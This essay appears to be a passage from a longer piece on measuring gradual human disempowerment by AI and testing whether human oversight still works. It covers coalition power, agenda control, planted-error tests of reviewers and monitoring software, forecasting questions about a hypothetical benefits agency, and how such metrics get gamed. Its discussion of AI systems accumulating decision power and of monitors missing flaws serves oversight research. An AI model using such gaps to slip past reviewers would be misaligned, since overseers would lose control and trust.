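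Moon and Boudreaux, of the research organisation RAND, propose measuring who has the power to decide outcomes. They call a group a decisive coalition if its agreement settles the outcome. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any single member would cost it that power. They would track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

Suppose a committee of five people decides by majority. Any three members can pass a decision, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all entirely human. If AI systems take two of the seats, only one of the ten is still entirely human, although every coalition needs at least one person. If AI systems take a third seat, they can outvote the people. A minimal coalition has three members throughout, so someone who tracked only its size would see no change.

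Counting votes can also miss the person or system that writes the options. In year eight of the benefits agency story, a human minister chooses between three sets of rules, all designed by AI. Formally, she holds all the power. Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control, and an auditor would have to record where the options came from to detect it. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux also suggests tracking how often people override AI, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. He and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" that governments and companies could run on new models.

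Raymond Douglas, who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit and colleagues, published a list of research projects on the problem in May 2025. He wanted someone to work out which features of the world matter, how to approximate and forecast them, and how to build a balanced set of indicators that allows for important things nobody can measure. He called this the project he most wished he could do but was making no effort to do. He also warned that governments may have reasons to reduce human influence, which is a good reason for someone else to publish the figures.

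Another of his projects is to study historical parallels, such as how the British aristocracy lost power. Historians could use such cases to test indicators. If data on land ownership or seats in government would have shown the aristocracy's decline only after it was over, similar measures would probably be too slow for AI.

### Testing the reviewers

Oversight is easier to measure than influence because an organisation can plant errors and check whether reviewers correct them. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), education experts reviewed identical student work with a deliberately wrong score. The researchers told some that a person had given the score and others that AI had. According to Monash University's *AI blind spot*, the experiment involved more than 1,300 teachers, who were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh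 score if they thought it came from AI. An organisation that tests its reviewers should therefore label planted errors the same way it labels real AI output.

AI companies often use software to monitor their AI agents and pass suspicious actions to human reviewers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both. If the software misses 20% of flaws and the reviewers miss 30% of those it passes on, 44% get through (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3). A company that tested only its software would report 20%. The paper found that nobody had yet run, or at least publicly shared, a comparable test of the reviewers.

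It also proposes timing how long a company takes to flag a bad action, review it and fix the problem. This could reveal a backlog that a catch rate would miss, because reviewers who catch every flaw may still act too late to prevent harm.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests tracking real defects in AI-generated work and how long people take to discover them. Real defects are more representative than planted ones, but recent work will look cleaner than older work because people have had less time to find its faults. To correct for this, a company should compare only the defects found within a fixed period, such as six months, after each piece of work is done.

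Regulators may come to expect such tests. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes a British parliamentary committee's view that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough for meaningful involvement. The EU's AI Act requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to be able to override them. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) predicts that compliance checks will range from simple checklists to experiments on whether the oversight works. Experiments provide better evidence but require expertise that many organisations lack.

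### A lake that stopped freezing

The way a trend is displayed also affects how people see it. Princeton, New Jersey, rarely suffers dramatic effects of climate change, but a student there noticed that the local lake had not frozen for several winters in a row. Old newspapers showed that skating on the lake had declined steeply over a century, and long-term residents said they missed it. According to *Informing the Boiling Frog*, this led researchers to ask whether yes-or-no records, such as whether a lake froze each winter, make slow change easier to see.

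The main experiments in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025) involved 799 people. Some saw a graph of a town's winter temperatures, and others saw a record of whether its lake froze each year. In the version with a fictional town, the researchers generated the two sets of data with equally strong trends.

People who saw the lake record thought climate change had affected the town more than people who saw the temperature record did. The difference was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54), so the average person in the lake group gave a higher rating than about two-thirds of the temperature group. The lake group also thought the temperature had changed more, although they had seen no temperatures.

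Follow-up experiments with 398 people suggested a reason. Those who saw yes-or-no data were more likely to think the pattern had shifted suddenly, and they agreed more about when it had shifted. The researchers call the sudden shift an "illusion" because the underlying change was gradual.

They defend the method by saying they didn't cherry-pick data, since both displays reflected equivalent trends. That is fair, but the experiments can't show which group was closer to the truth, because there is no correct rating of how much a fictional town has suffered. If people usually underestimate slow change, the lake record may correct their error. It may also lead them to look for a cause in the wrong year. For example, a manager who thinks reviewing collapsed in 2029 might blame that year's software update for a decline that began in 2026.

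The choice of threshold can do more damage. For example, if an organisation reports only whether reviewers caught at least 80% of planted errors, its reports won't show a six-year decline in the share caught if that share stays above 80%.

| Year | Share caught | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Pass |
| 2 | 90% | Pass |
| 3 | 85% | Pass |
| 4 | 81% | Pass |
| 5 | 79% | Fail |
| 6 | 78% | Fail |

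The report shows no change while the share falls by 14 points, then shows a sudden failure after it falls by two more. Someone who chose the threshold after seeing the results could make the failure appear in almost any year. The organisation can avoid both problems by fixing the threshold in advance and publishing the percentages beside the passes and fails.

### Three questions about the benefits agency

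With a forecasting question, people estimate how likely an event is, and someone later checks whether it happened. The prediction market Manifold has a question called *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, which comes from a study by the Forecasting Research Institute. In one snapshot, Manifold users put the chance at 34%. Such a question needs a very strict definition, or two people could agree on every fact in 2030 and still disagree about the answer.

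"Oversight is eroding" is just as vague, but one can turn it into narrower questions. Suppose an independent audit office first tested the benefits agency in 2027, repeats its tests in 2028, and must publish the new results by 31 March 2029.

| Question | Data source | The answer is "yes" if |
|---|---|---|
| Are caseworkers missing more errors? | 400 files, each with one planted error, mixed into the ordinary work | They correct fewer than 70% of the errors, compared with 80% in 2027 |
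| Are caseworkers overruling the AI too rarely? | The agency's decision log, and a panel's check of 2,000 random recommendations | They overrule fewer than half as many of the 2,000 as the panel finds wrong |
| Has the agency lost the ability to work without AI? | A surprise exercise in which staff decide 200 new claims unaided | They decide fewer than 90% correctly within ten working days |

The question about overruling follows *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which suggests comparing how often people override a machine with how often it is wrong. The caseworkers' 97% agreement with their system would be worrying if the system were wrong in 10% of cases, but not if it were wrong in 3% and the caseworkers had overruled it in those cases.

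The rules should also cover missing data. If the agency refuses a test, the answer to that question should be "yes". Otherwise, a failing agency could avoid a bad result by refusing. The sample also has to be large enough. If the true catch rate is 80%, chance alone could move the result by about four points either way with 400 planted errors, and by about 11 points with 50, which is enough to cross the threshold when nothing has changed.

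Forecasters should say beforehand what each answer would imply. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the agency will permanently lose control of its rules, and a 30% chance that caseworkers will fail the test with planted errors. She might say that a failure would raise her first estimate to 34% and a pass would lower it to 14%. These figures are consistent because 0.3 × 34% + 0.7 × 14% = 20%. If neither answer would change that estimate, the question has no bearing on her disagreement with anyone else.

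Even good forecasting questions may do little to settle disagreements about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* examined why two groups disagreed about the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The typical pair of forecasters was 22.7 percentage points apart. The researchers expected one of their best questions to close that gap by only about 1.2 points when its answer became known in 2030. Questions about one agency would probably do even less to settle the debate over gradual disempowerment, but a minister could use them to find out whether her own department's checks still work.

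### How the answers could mislead

In the 1970s the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it to control something. People now usually put Goodhart's law more simply, as the idea that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

If the agency's managers lose their bonuses when caseworkers miss planted errors, they might train staff to spot only the kinds of error auditors usually plant. Caseworkers could also send almost every file back for correction, which would catch nearly all the planted errors but make thousands of claimants wait months for no reason. The audit office would therefore have to count false alarms as well.

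The result could mislead even if nobody cheated. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on ten psychology papers in which researchers had planted 100 errors. Their early errors were so basic that the models found them at once, and the researchers had to delete important information from the papers to make the test hard enough. If the auditors also made their planted errors harder to find between 2027 and 2028, the catch rate would fall even though the caseworkers were as good as before. The auditors should save some unused errors from the first batch for later years.

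The target for overruling would be even easier to meet dishonestly. Suppose the AI makes 10,000 recommendations and 300 are wrong. If a manager tells caseworkers to overrule 3% of recommendations and they pick 300 at random, on average they would correct nine mistakes and spoil 291 good decisions, but the number of overrules would match the number of errors. To prevent this, the rule could count only overrules that the panel agrees with. A very accurate AI causes a different problem, because if the panel found only four errors in 2,000 recommendations, one or two cases could decide the answer.

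The agency could pass the surprise exercise by keeping a small team of experts just for the exercise. The team might decide all 200 claims correctly, even though the agency receives 3,000 claims a week and nobody else there knows how to handle them. To prevent this, the auditors could choose the staff at random. They could also ask how long the agency would need to train enough people for its full workload.

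Oversight could also fail for other reasons even if all three tests went well. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) points out that oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether people can identify them and whether the available interventions work. A commenter on the forum post about measuring disempowerment adds that organisations may correctly identify a problem but ignore it because they fear legal liability, or respond too slowly. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends checking afterwards whether reviewers were able to change the outcome.

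### Whether measuring crowds out what matters

These tests would miss some of the most important things in the agency. No auditor could plant a harsh rule to see which caseworkers resisted it, and a minister wouldn't want a score for resistance. Once the agency has a catch rate to improve, it may spend its time and money on that and lose interest in whether caseworkers still have the judgement and courage to object. Influence over culture is even harder to quantify.

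The objection is sound, but an agency without these tests would still have targets. It already measures waiting times, costs and complaints, all of which improved as its caseworkers lost influence. With a catch rate, someone worried about oversight at least has a figure to compare with the savings. Sturgeon and colleagues similarly argue for measuring human agency even though people disagree about what it is, because the usual alternative is a simple measure such as whether users gave a reply a thumbs up.

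The agency can limit the damage by using the results as a warning instead of a basis for bonuses. A low catch rate would lead auditors to interview caseworkers and read whole files, and managers would have less to gain from manipulating the rate. But some pressure to improve a score can be useful. In the discussion of his project list, Douglas suggested that AI companies might take easy steps to make their models emotionally healthier for users if they had a good set of tests to aim for.

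The auditors should also publish a list of what they couldn't measure, as Douglas's proposal implies. They could ask caseworkers each year when they last refused to apply a recommendation and what happened next. The answers wouldn't produce a reliable percentage, but if nobody could remember refusing, the auditors would learn something that the catch rate doesn't measure.
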